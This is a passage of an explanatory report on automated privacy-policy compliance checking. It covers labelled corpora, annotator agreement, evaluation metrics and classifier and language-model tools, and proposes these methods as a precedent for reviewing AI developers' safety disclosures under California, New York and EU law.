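# Automated privacy-policy compliance analysis as a precedent for reviewing AI safety disclosures

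## Privacy policies, AI safety disclosures and how checking tools are scored

Automated privacy-policy compliance analysis uses software to read privacy policies, sort the statements in them and check those statements against the law. A privacy policy is the public document in which an organisation says what personal data it collects, why, with whom it shares the data and what rights people have. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, covers 290 papers on privacy documents from 2010 to 2025. Of these, 130 deal with documents that conflict with the law, with one another or with the software they describe.

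AI developers have begun to publish a similar kind of document, called a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. Publishing one used to be voluntary. California has required it of the largest developers since 1 January 2026, New York's requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Public officials now have to read these frameworks, which is close to the task privacy researchers have spent more than a decade trying to automate.

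### What privacy law requires companies to write

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to give people certain information. Controllers usually do this in a privacy policy, although the GDPR does not require a document by that name. Article 13 covers data that the controller collects from the person directly, and Article 14 covers data that it obtains elsewhere. *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies* (Cory, Raschke and colleagues, 2025) condenses the two articles into 21 items. These include the controller's name and contact details, the purpose and legal basis of the processing, how long the controller keeps the data, who receives them, whether they leave the European Economic Area, and eight rights, such as access, erasure and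 complaining to an authority.

Several of these items are conditional. A controller must give a contact for its data protection officer only if it has one, and must explain its "legitimate interests" only if it relies on them as its legal basis. A policy that omits these items may therefore be lawful, and it is often impossible to tell from the text alone.

Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language. Cory and colleagues point out that the controller must explain what people's rights imply and how to exercise them, not merely list them. Testing whether a policy does this is much harder than testing whether a contact address is missing.

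The California Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in 2004, well before the GDPR, requires commercial websites and online services that collect personally identifiable information about Californians to post a privacy policy conspicuously. The policy must state its effective date and list the categories of information the operator collects and the categories of third parties that may receive it. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, applies to larger businesses and to those that trade heavily in personal data. Their policies must explain consumers' rights, list the categories of personal information the business collected, sold or disclosed in the preceding twelve months, and be updated at least once a year.

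All these disclosure duties are meant to let people decide whether to use a service and to give authorities a written statement to hold the company to. But Pan and colleagues report that many studies have found policies long, vague and hard to understand, and that mismatches between what policies say and what the software does are widespread.

### What AI law requires developers to write

"AI safety disclosure" covers several kinds of document. In a safety framework, a developer sets out its general rules for which capabilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and what to do when a model has them. A model card or system card accompanies the release of one model and describes its intended uses, test results and safeguards. A risk report gives a developer's argument about how much danger its models pose with those safeguards in place, and sometimes includes models that only its own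 staff use. An incident report notifies an authority that something has gone wrong. Companies use these names inconsistently, and the statutes use different ones.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the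 model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. Public.Law's copy of *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow from them, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models internally. The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Seven of its items are plain facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card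 that contains all this satisfies the duty, so the required items may appear anywhere in a much longer document.

Some disclosures go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months by default. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's public records law does not cover either kind of filing. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

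New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's law closely, often word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that gave it its present form on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten topics as California's law but requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, rather than how it "approaches" them. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying their owners and contacts, and the responsible state office may add reporting requirements by regulation. The official code, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and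 Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date for the whole article. Registration for large developers had opened by mid-November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, according to a comparison by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. With some exceptions for open-source models, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation ready for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without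 undue delay.

The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into specific documents. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter write a framework and, before releasing a model, a model report, and they send both to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, so only officials see much of the European material. Signing is voluntary, but providers that do not sign must show compliance in another way. The AI Act set 2 August 2025 as the date the duties start to apply to new models and 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission can start enforcing them. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

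Illinois has enacted the same type of statute as California and New York, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California's government recommended going further, with baseline standards set by the state, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law.

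### Why the two are comparable

Privacy policies and AI safety disclosures both describe company conduct that outsiders mostly cannot see. Companies write them in free prose, under a legal duty, and an authority with few staff has to interpret them. SB 53 depends heavily on that interpretation. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety and accountability. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims.

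It is unclear how much verification will happen. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Staffing is also limited, at least in New York, where the AI oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

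The comparison with privacy policies is limited by scale. Cory and colleagues collected 703,791 English-language policies of Android apps, too many for any authority to read by hand. Only a few companies train models using more than 10^26 operations. An AI regulator would therefore have to justify using software by the length and technical difficulty of the documents, how often they change and the need to compare them with one another.

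### How to score a checking tool

Suppose a tool looks for policies that lack a required item. It raises a flag, a report of a possible problem that no person has confirmed yet, whenever it finds no trace of the item. Comparing the flags with the correct answers gives four counts: true positives (TP), which are flags that point to a real problem; false positives (FP), which are flags on policies that are in order; false negatives (FN), the real problems without a flag; and true negatives (TN), the policies in order that the tool left alone. The usual measures follow from these counts:

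- Precision, the share of flags that are correct: TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall, the share of real problems that the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

In a hypothetical set of 100 privacy policies, 10 omit how long the company keeps data.

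| | Item missing | Item present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises a flag | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Tool raises no flag | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The tool classifies 90 of 100 policies correctly, an accuracy of 90%. A program that never raised a flag would be just as accurate, because 90 of the policies are compliant. The tool flags 8 of the 10 noncompliant policies, so its recall is 80%. Only 8 of its 16 flags are correct, so its precision is 50%, and its F1 score is about 0.62.

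The choice of what counts as a "positive" matters just as much. Many studies score how well a tool finds statements that are present, which is natural when the task is labelling text. Scored that way, the same tool with the same ten errors has a precision of 82 out of 84, a recall of 82 out of 90 and an F1 score of 0.94. For an authority looking for omissions, the relevant F1 score is still 0.62.

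Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If the tool has the same error rates but checks 1,000 policies of which only 10 lack the item, it still finds 8 of them but now raises 88 false flags. Precision drops to about 8%, while accuracy increases slightly to 91%. Precision measured on a test set with many violations is therefore a poor guide to precision in a population where violations are rare.

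Published results do not always include the numbers needed to judge a tool's performance. In Cory and colleagues' overview of earlier work, most studies report precision, recall and F1, but one from 2018 reports only accuracy and one from 2024 only precision. When a study covers many categories, researchers must also choose how to average the scores. A macro-average gives every category equal weight, while a micro-average pools all decisions, so common categories have more influence on the result.

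All of these measures presuppose correct answers, and in this field the answers come from people who read the policies and label them. Annotator agreement is how often people who label the same text independently choose the same label. Since some matches would happen by luck, researchers usually correct for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of cases on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Imagine that the table above shows two lawyers, one in the rows and one in the columns. They agree on 90 policies. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 77.2% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.772) / (1 − 0.772), or about 0.56. Krippendorff's alpha, defined as 1 minus the ratio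 of observed to expected disagreement, does the same job for any number of annotators and tolerates gaps in the labels. When agreement is low, a tool's score partly measures whose reading it happens to share.

### Four questions about a disclosure

A score also means little unless the reader knows what the tool was checking. The simplest check is whether the text mentions an item at all, such as a retention period in a privacy policy or outside assessors in a safety framework. A completeness check does this for every item that a law requires, and is well suited to the seven plain facts in a Californian transparency report.

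A text can mention a required topic without saying enough about it. "We keep your data for as long as necessary" mentions retention but doesn't tell the reader how long the data is kept. A safety framework could likewise promise to involve external experts "where appropriate" without committing the developer to anything. Article 12 of the GDPR and the words "in detail" in the RAISE Act both bear on whether a text says enough, but neither provides a way to measure it.

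Checking consistency means comparing statements. A company may deny in one paragraph of its policy that it shares location data, then list advertisers as recipients of that data in another. For AI developers, it also means comparing statements across documents, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to have outside testing done before every release but describes none in the system card for a new model, the two documents together are evidence of a possible breach.

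Reading a disclosure cannot establish whether it is true, because a false statement can be complete, detailed and consistent. Both American statutes forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A researcher can check a mobile app's privacy policy by installing the app and recording what data it sends. The corresponding evidence about an AI developer, such as test logs and records of how its staff use an unreleased model, is mostly inside the company.

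## How lawyers' readings of policies became labelled datasets

Researchers score checking tools against labelled corpora, which are sets of policies in which people have marked passages with agreed categories. The best known is OPP-115 ("Online Privacy Policies, set of 115"), which dates from 2016. A survey, *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), describes it as the most widely used. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) still used the human labels on ten of its policies to judge labels produced by language models.

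### Building OPP-115

For *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (2016), Wilson, Schaub and colleagues wanted a mix of large companies, whose legal teams often write and frequently update their policies, and smaller ones. During May 2015 they searched for the top five queries for each trend on Google Trends and took the first five websites from each of the first ten pages of results, collecting 1,799 sites. They sorted the sites into 15 sectors, ranked those in each sector by how often they had appeared, and drew two at random from each quarter of the ranking, for a total of 120. They kept only sites of US companies with a policy in English and replaced the rest with new draws. Some policies covered more than one of the chosen sites (Disney's applied to both disney.go.com and espn.go.com), so the corpus contains 115 policies.

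A small group of privacy experts, public-policy experts and legal scholars based the categories on what companies wrote in their policies rather than on what any law required them to write. They identified data practices in several policies, applied the resulting scheme to more policies and revised it over several rounds.

The scheme has ten categories, each with its own attributes. The category User Choice/Control, for example, has four mandatory attributes (the type of choice, its scope, the type of personal information and the purpose) and one optional attribute, the type of user. Each attribute takes a value from a fixed list. Because policies are often vague, "Unspecified" is a valid value for every attribute. *PolicyQA* (Ahmad, Tian and colleagues, 2020) reproduces two labelled phrases from Amazon's policy. The phrase "responding to your requests" has the category First Party Collection/Use,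 the attribute "Purpose" and the value "Additional service/feature". The phrase "Third-Party Advertisers" has the category Third Party Sharing/Collection, the attribute "Third Party Entity" and the value "Unnamed third party".

Ten law students labelled the policies, with three students independently reading each one. An online tool split the policies into 3,792 paragraph-length segments and showed them one at a time. For every data practice they found, the students picked a category, chose values for its attributes and highlighted the words that supported their choice. Each reading of a policy took 72 minutes on average, so the whole corpus took about 400 hours.

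The students produced about 23,200 labelled data practices, 128,000 attribute values and 103,000 highlighted passages. These counts were taken before their work was merged, so a practice that all three students found is counted three times. The table gives the number of practices in each category and the students' agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers.

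| Category | What it covers | Practices | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Track | Whether the site honours browsers' "do not track" signals | 90 | 0.91 |
| International and Specific Audiences | Practices for particular groups, such as children or Californians | 941 | 0.87 |
| First Party Collection/Use | How and why the company collects data | 8,956 | 0.76 |
| Third Party Sharing/Collection | How others receive or collect data | 5,230 | 0.76 |
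| User Access, Edit and Deletion | Whether and how users can see, change or delete their data | 747 | 0.74 |
| Policy Change | How users learn of changes to the policy | 550 | 0.73 |
| Data Security | How the company protects data | 1,009 | 0.67 |
| User Choice/Control | Options open to users | 1,791 | 0.61 |
| Data Retention | How long the company keeps data | 370 | 0.55 |
| Other | Introductions, contact details and anything else | 3,551 | 0.49 |

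Wilson and colleagues suggest that the two categories with the highest agreement have the most recognisable cues. A passage about Do Not Track, for instance, usually contains that phrase. Apart from the catch-all category, the students agreed least about data retention, which is one of the items the GDPR requires companies to disclose.

These figures only measure whether the students found the same category somewhere in the same segment. Wilson and colleagues warn that the usual rules of thumb for kappa don't directly apply, because nobody had asked the students to label whole segments. They published no comparable figures for the attributes, although these contain much of what a regulator would want to know. One attribute records whether the company does something or promises not to. *Privacy Washing* (2026), a paper on contradictions in policies, counts 692 "does not" labels in the corpus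 and calls their reliability uncertain.

To merge the students' work, Wilson and colleagues looked for labels from different students with the same category in the same segment. They scored each possible group by how much the highlighted passages overlapped, then merged those above a threshold, taking groups of three before pairs. Each merged practice received the attribute value that most of the students had chosen, or "Unspecified" if no value had a majority, as happened in about a third of mergers. The merged passage ran from the first word that any of the students had highlighted to the last. Wilson and colleagues kept practices that only one student had found, because they thought these had substantial value too.

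Because of this procedure, "Unspecified" in the merged data can mean either that the policy was silent on a point or that the students disagreed about it. Anyone who trains a tool on the merged labels to find vague policies will mix up the two.

Wilson and colleagues used a simpler rule for their own classifiers, applying a category to a segment if at least two of the three students had found it there.

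### Later corpora

Having three people read every policy is expensive, and most later corpora reduce that expense in some way. In *MAPS*, Zimmeck, Story and colleagues (2019) built APP-350 to train a system that compares apps' policies with their code. It contains the policies of all 247 Android apps in Google's store with more than 50 million installs, and of 103 chosen at random from apps with more than 5 million. One lawyer labelled all 350 policies. Two law students independently relabelled 35 of them, and agreement among the three readers averaged a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. By the convention Zimmeck and colleagues cite, agreement is good above 0.8 and doubtful below 0.67. Agreement was below 0.67 for seven of the 34 practices in their results.

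The lowest value, 0.49, is for third parties' access to the serial number of a phone's SIM card. Agreement values for rare practices are not very informative, whether high or low. Three readers each judged 35 policies, and only two of those 105 judgements were that the policy mentioned this practice, so a single disagreement about one policy is enough to produce such a low value. Another practice scored a perfect 1.00 because no reader found it in any policy.

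*APPSI-139* (2026) describes a similar shortcut. Five lawyers tested their agreement on five documents and reached a kappa of 0.892. They then divided the labelling of 139 app policies by subtask, with one expert assigned to each subtask.

PrivacyQA, introduced in *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (Ravichander, Black and colleagues, 2019), starts from what users want to know. Online workers saw an app's store page, but not its privacy policy, and wrote questions they would like to ask a trusted privacy assistant, 1,750 in all about 35 apps. Seven experts with legal training then marked the sentences in each policy that were relevant to the answer. Ahmad and colleagues built PolicyQA without any new reading of policies. They reused passages that students had highlighted for OPP-115, so any misreading in OPP-115 carries over. Two annotators wrote questions that those passages answered,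 which gave 25,017 examples from 714 questions. The answers average 13.5 words, compared with about 140 in PrivacyQA.

PrivaSeer is far larger than any of these and has no labels for data practices. Srinath, Wilson and Giles (2020), in *Privacy at Scale*, began with 3.9 million web addresses that contained "privacy" or both "data" and "protection". They discarded pages that were not in English, used a classifier to remove pages that were not privacy policies, checked that each site's homepage led to the policy and deleted duplicates. This left 1,005,781 policies. Researchers can use a collection like this to study how companies write, and to train a language model on policy language before training it for a specific task on a smaller, labelled corpus.

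The twelve labels in C3PA, released in 2024, correspond to disclosures that the California Consumer Privacy Act requires, such as the categories of personal information the company sells and the consumer's right to have information corrected. Six law students, three to a policy, marked nearly 49,000 passages in the policies of 411 organisations. More than half of these organisations are data brokers on California's official register, which are very likely to be subject to the act. The students met every week to discuss their disagreements, and over eight weeks the average overlap between their highlighted passages rose from an F1 score of 0.46 to 0.70. They agreed, for example, that general contact details do not count as a method for exercising one's rights. Such discussion makes labels more consistent, but a court might still read the law differently.

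The Open Privacy Policy Taxonomy dataset of January 2026 uses language models in place of the law students. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, had three models from different companies sort 3,651 segments from 123 companies' policies into 14 categories, and took the majority label. The models' kappa was 0.858, higher than the law students' kappa in eight of their ten categories. Brackin cautions that this agreement shows consistency, not correctness. The models followed the same prompt and probably share training data, and he had refined the prompt on the same policies they later labelled.

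| Corpus | Purpose | Policies | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPP-115 (2016) | Describing websites' data practices | 115 | Three law students per policy |
| APP-350 (2019) | Comparing apps' policies with their code | 350 | One lawyer, with two students relabelling 35 policies |
| PrivacyQA (2019) | Answering users' questions | 35 | Seven legally trained experts, at least three for each test question |
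| PolicyQA (2020) | Answering questions with short phrases | 115 | OPP-115's highlighted passages |
| PrivaSeer (2020) | Studying policy language on a large scale | 1,005,781 | None |
| C3PA (2024) | Finding disclosures that Californian law requires | 411 | Three law students per policy |
| Open Privacy Policy Taxonomy (2026) | Finding practices disclosed only in regional sections | 123 | Three language models |

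### Why skilled readers disagree

*Taking disagreements into consideration* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OPP-115. A sentence in one policy says that people who do not wish to share their PIN "always have the option to not provide the information" or not to use the MediaNews websites that require it. The students gave this sentence three different labels, each defensible. It offers people a way to withhold data, which suggests User Choice/Control. It also implies that some of the websites collect PINs, which suggests First Party Collection/Use. A reader who thinks that staying away from a website is no real choice might label it Other.

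If the three students each chose a different label, no label has a majority. A rule that requires two votes would leave the sentence out of all three categories, while a rule that accepts any student's label would put it in all three.

Ambiguous wording is only one cause of disagreement. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 of their test questions and found that the experts disagreed on 26. In 11 cases, the experts had understood the user's question differently. "Who can contact me through the app", for example, could be about the app's features or about who gets the user's data. In 4 cases they relied on different evidence about whether the company did something, and in 2 some of them accepted a partial answer. Another 6 had various causes, including personal views. Only 3 of the 100 questions led the experts to interpret the policy itself differently, but the study counted a disagreement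 only when the passages they had marked did not overlap at all.

Readers may also agree on what a passage means but not on where it begins and ends. *Beyond GDPR* (2026), a study of augmented-reality apps, traces some disagreements between experts and a language model to poorly formatted web pages. Software had split the pages' headings and lists into fragments with little context, and the experts and the model attached labels at different points.

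People also differ in how much evidence they require. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), a study of French court decisions, two legally trained readers judged whether a court had applied an article of law without citing it. They disagreed on 339 of 1,015 cases. One answered yes 67% of the time and the other 50%. The study refers to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the core of a legal concept, where its application is clear, and its "penumbra", where it is uncertain.

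Zimmeck and colleagues defend corpora with low agreement by pointing out that a classifier can learn well from inconsistent labels as long as the disagreement looks like random noise, and they report that the disagreement in their corpus did. But when one reader consistently says yes more often than another, the disagreement is not random, and a classifier trained on one reader's labels will learn that reader's threshold. In a corpus that a single lawyer labelled, only the double-labelled sample can reveal this difference.

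Disagreement between readers may be useful to a regulator. Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues argue in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* that differences in how people interpret policies indicate that the policies may be misleading the public, and that such policies could be legally unfair and deceptive. Merging the readers' labels into one per passage discards this information.

### What merging does to a classifier's score

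Wang and colleagues measured how much the merging rule matters. They split OPP-115 into 13,209 sentences and made several answer keys from the same students' labels. Under the "union" rule, a sentence belongs to a category if at least one of its three readers put it there. Majority vote requires at least two readers, and complete agreement requires all three. Other keys used the labels of one student or of a particular pair. They trained four kinds of classifier on each key, from simple word-based methods to neural networks, and tested them on held-out sentences.

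Merging the students' labels by majority vote gave higher scores than merging them by union, on every measure, in every category and with every kind of classifier. Stricter merging rules generally raised scores further. For the Other category, the F1 score rose from 0.82 with individual students' labels to 0.91 with labels on which all the students agreed. Switching the kind of classifier changed results by no more than 0.02, whereas switching the merging rule changed them by 0.03 to 0.06. A researcher could therefore raise scores more by choosing a convenient merging rule than by building a better classifier.

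Classifiers trained on unanimous labels also had an easier test, because the test labels were merged in the same way as the training labels, so their higher scores don't show that they are better at classifying policy text. Under complete agreement, a sentence that two of three students labelled as third-party sharing counts as not being about sharing. Requiring unanimity also leaves few examples to learn from, with only 39 sentences unanimously labelled for retention and only 6 for Do Not Track. Wang and colleagues recommend giving results for each category separately and reporting the gap between the union and complete-agreement scores to show how much a result depends on human disagreement.

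Brackin's results show the same dependence. When he tested his method on OPP-115, it matched the students' majority label on 81.3% of the segments where all three students had agreed, but on only 57.7% of those where they had not. It is unclear how many of the mismatches on the disputed segments are errors. Ravichander and colleagues put human performance on PrivacyQA at an F1 score of 0.69, so a tool that scored much higher would not necessarily read policies better than a lawyer.

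### Categories older than the law

OPP-115's policies date from 2015, three years before the GDPR began to apply. Cory and colleagues note that its categories do not match the regulation's requirements and that since 2021 researchers have increasingly extended them or built new datasets around Articles 13 and 14. For example, none of the ten categories is for the legal basis of processing or the right to complain to an authority. The Usable Privacy Policy Project's *Data and Tools* page, which hosts OPP-115, offers a table from 2020 that links the corpus's labels to articles of the GDPR. The table makes the old labels easier to use in a legal check, but it does not add labels to passages that were left unmarked.

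The gap is wider for Californian law. Only one of C3PA's twelve disclosures, the categories of personal information collected, has a direct counterpart in OPP-115. Classifiers trained on C3PA found no match for eight of the twelve in OPP-115's labelled passages. Relabelling the old policies would not help much, because companies in 2015 had no reason to describe rights that California had not yet created.

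Labels taken from a statute also go out of date when the statute changes. Two of C3PA's twelve disclosures, on the right to correct information and the right to limit its use, come from amendments that took effect in 2023. An authority could take labels for AI safety frameworks from the ten topics in SB 53, but it would have to revise the labels and have people reread the documents whenever the legislature changed the list.

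Brackin's taxonomy has categories for newer subjects, including the sale of data, automated decisions and sensitive data. He could not check these categories against OPP-115, which lacks them, and independent human readers have not yet validated them. About half of the cases in which he found a practice disclosed only in a regional section depend on these categories.

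## How software sorts the statements in a policy

Suppose a privacy policy contains the sentence "We may share your location with our advertising partners to show you relevant offers." Before software can check the policy, it has to recognize that this sentence is about sharing data and identify which data the company may share, with whom and why. In Cory and colleagues' overview of the field, almost all studies up to 2018 did this with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to assign categories to text. Other researchers wrote rules that pick out the parts of each sentence. The first study in the overview to use language models, general text-processing AI models that follow written instructions, dates from 2023.

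### Trained classifiers

For *Polisis*, Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues (2018) trained a set of neural networks on OPP-115, the corpus that law students labelled. Language models have since surpassed this approach, but *Polisis* shows clearly what a classifier needs.

Polisis loads a policy's web page in a browser, removes menus, headers and footers, and divides the remaining text into segments. On the 200 most popular websites, the text it collected covered an average of 99.08% of what the researchers gathered by hand. Lists are harder to divide because a bullet point that reads "your location" means little without the line that introduces the list, while a long list kept in one piece can mix unrelated practices. Polisis merges short items (up to 20 words) and their introduction into one paragraph, and makes each longer item a separate paragraph that starts with the introduction. It then splits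 the policy at the page's own paragraph breaks and divides long paragraphs further by grouping sentences with similar meanings.

The next step turns words into numbers. Older classifiers relied on which words occurred in a text and how often, so one trained on examples containing "delete" could fail on a sentence with "erase". Polisis represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers computed from the contexts where it appears, so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. Computing these vectors requires a lot of text but no labels, and Harkous and colleagues used 130,326 Android app policies. They also computed vectors for fragments of three to six letters so the software can handle misspelled words and words it has never encountered.

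A neural network then processes the vectors of a few neighbouring words at a time and detects combinations that indicate a category, anywhere in the segment. It gives each of OPP-115's ten categories a probability, and the segment receives every category with a probability above 0.5. Another 20 networks, one for each attribute, estimate details such as the type of information and the purpose. Polisis uses only the attributes that belong to the chosen categories, so it ignores an estimated retention period if the segment is about changes to the policy. For the sentence about location, the correct output would be Third Party Sharing/Collection, with "location" as the type of information and "advertising" as the purpose.

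Harkous and colleagues tested Polisis in two applications, one of which used simple rules to turn its labels into privacy icons that summarise a policy. The icons matched those derived from human labels in 88.4% of cases. This tests the classifiers indirectly, because a wrong label counts as an error only if it changes an icon. The researchers also used the icons to examine companies that certify privacy policies, and suggested that one of them, TRUSTe, might have been too permissive.

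The other application, PriBot, retrieved passages from the relevant policy to answer questions that consumers had asked on Twitter. Experts judged its first passage correct for 68% of the questions, and at least one of its top three for 82%. The 700 online workers who rated the answers found at least one of the top three passages relevant for 89% of the questions. Lay readers were thus somewhat easier to satisfy than experts, so developers who test a tool only on users may overestimate its accuracy.

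A classifier of this kind can only recognise what people have labelled often enough. OPP-115 contains 138 attribute values, but Polisis covers only the 122 that had more than 20 examples. Covering a new legal requirement would take new labelled examples and retraining. Polisis also doesn't link the labels to one another. If a paragraph mentions location, purchase history, advertisers and a payment company, Polisis can detect all four but does not establish who receives which data.

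### Extracting who does what with which data

Semantic role labelling breaks a sentence into an action and its participants. In the example, "share" is the action, "we" is the party performing it, "your location" is the data, "our advertising partners" is the receiver and "to show you relevant offers" is the purpose. PolicyLint, a tool from 2019, reduces such a sentence to pairs of an organisation and a type of data. PurPliance, from 2021, also records the purpose.

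Both tools analyse each sentence in isolation, but policies often spread information about one practice over several sections. Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) read 200 policies for *PoliGraph* and found that 135 discussed the same types of data in different sections. The travel company KAYAK, for example, defines "personal information" in one section of its policy to include location and device information, and states in another that it shares "personal information" with travel partners. A tool that reads one sentence at a time records the sharing but misses that the shared data may include a user's location.

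PoliGraph represents the whole policy as a knowledge graph, a network whose points are organisations and types of data. A "collect" link connects an organisation to the data it receives, with the purposes of collection attached. A "subsume" link connects a general term to a more specific one, such as "device information" to "IP address".

To build the graph, the software analyses the grammar of each sentence, splits lists into separate items, converts different wordings of a term to a standard form and sorts purposes into classes. It also works out what expressions such as "this information" refer to. In KAYAK's policy, "this information" refers to location, so the software can link the purpose "to provide features" to the collection of location data.

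The graph also supports inferences about statements that no sentence makes explicitly. In the notation of Cui and colleagues, collect(n, d) means that organisation n collects data type d. It holds if there is a "collect" link from some n′ to some d′ such that

subsume(n′, n) and subsume(d′, d)

where every term subsumes itself and the relation carries through a chain of links. KAYAK's travel partners receive personal information, personal information includes device information, and device information includes IP addresses, so the graph implies that travel partners may receive IP addresses. This is a broad reading of the policy, because a company that shares "personal information" with a partner doesn't necessarily share every kind of it.

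Some policies never explain their general terms. PoliGraph fills these gaps using a separate hierarchy of terms, such as one based on the definitions in the California Consumer Privacy Act. Keeping the policy's own definitions apart from the outside ones also makes it possible to compare the two and find companies that describe location data as non-personal.

In manual checks on app policies, PoliGraph found about 70% of the statements about data collection, and 97% of the statements it extracted were correct. PolicyLint found 30%. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier study in which PolicyLint, Polisis and a related tool reasoned incorrectly about more than half of the policies examined.

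### Instructing a language model to mark the words

A language model needs labelled policies only for testing, not for training. The user describes the task in a prompt and supplies the text.

Cory and colleagues built a pipeline that marks the exact words in a policy that address each of their 21 GDPR items. The published version has four components. A classifier labels each passage with the requirements it addresses, and a retrieval step adds relevant material to the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation). A language model then marks the relevant words, and a self-correction step reviews the markings. The researchers tested seven models on two labelling schemes, their own and OPP-115's. Dividing the task this way and adding retrieval and classification significantly improved accuracy, particularly for well-structured requirements.

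The first version of the paper, from March 2025, used eight models without retrieval or passage classification. It shows in detail what language models did well or poorly when they had to do most of the work in one step.

In that version, software first strips the web page down to the policy and splits it into passages. A model judges whether the document is a privacy policy, answering "true", "false" or "unknown". Each passage keeps some context, such as the headings above it or, for a table cell, its row and column names. Many models could take in a whole policy at once, but Cory and colleagues expected them to overlook details in long texts.

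The prompt describes the 21 requirements with examples and instructs the model to mark the smallest phrase that carries the meaning. In the sentence about location, the model should mark "your location" as a category of data, "our advertising partners" as recipients and "show you relevant offers" as a purpose. It must also record whether a phrase affirms or denies a practice, since "we do not collect your location" mentions the same type of data as "we collect your location". If a sentence grants the right to "access and delete your data", the model must mark the rights to access and delete separately and include "your data" in both markings.

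Six experts prepared the correct answers for 200 policies. Two reviewers independently corrected a language model's markings of each passage, and a jury settled their differences. Each reviewer spent about 15 minutes per policy, roughly a fifth of the time one reading took for OPP-115. The final set contained 25,260 markings. Starting from a model's work probably explains much of the time saved, but it may also have favoured the models in the test, because a reviewer can easily overlook a phrase the model left unmarked.

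OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.73 for choosing the correct requirements for a passage and, after self-correction, 0.58 for marking the correct words. The table lists its word-level scores for ten of the requirements.

| Requirement | Example | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's contact details | The company's e-mail address | 0.86 |
| Controller's name | "AppDeveloper Ltd" | 0.80 |
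| Categories of data | "e-mail address" | 0.73 |
| Recipients of data | "Google Analytics" | 0.66 |
| Purpose of processing | "to improve our services" | 0.49 |
| Source of data | "from third parties" | 0.41 |
| Retention period | "for 6 months" | 0.39 |
| Legal basis | "your consent" | 0.37 |
| Legitimate interests | "to protect our services" | 0.30 |
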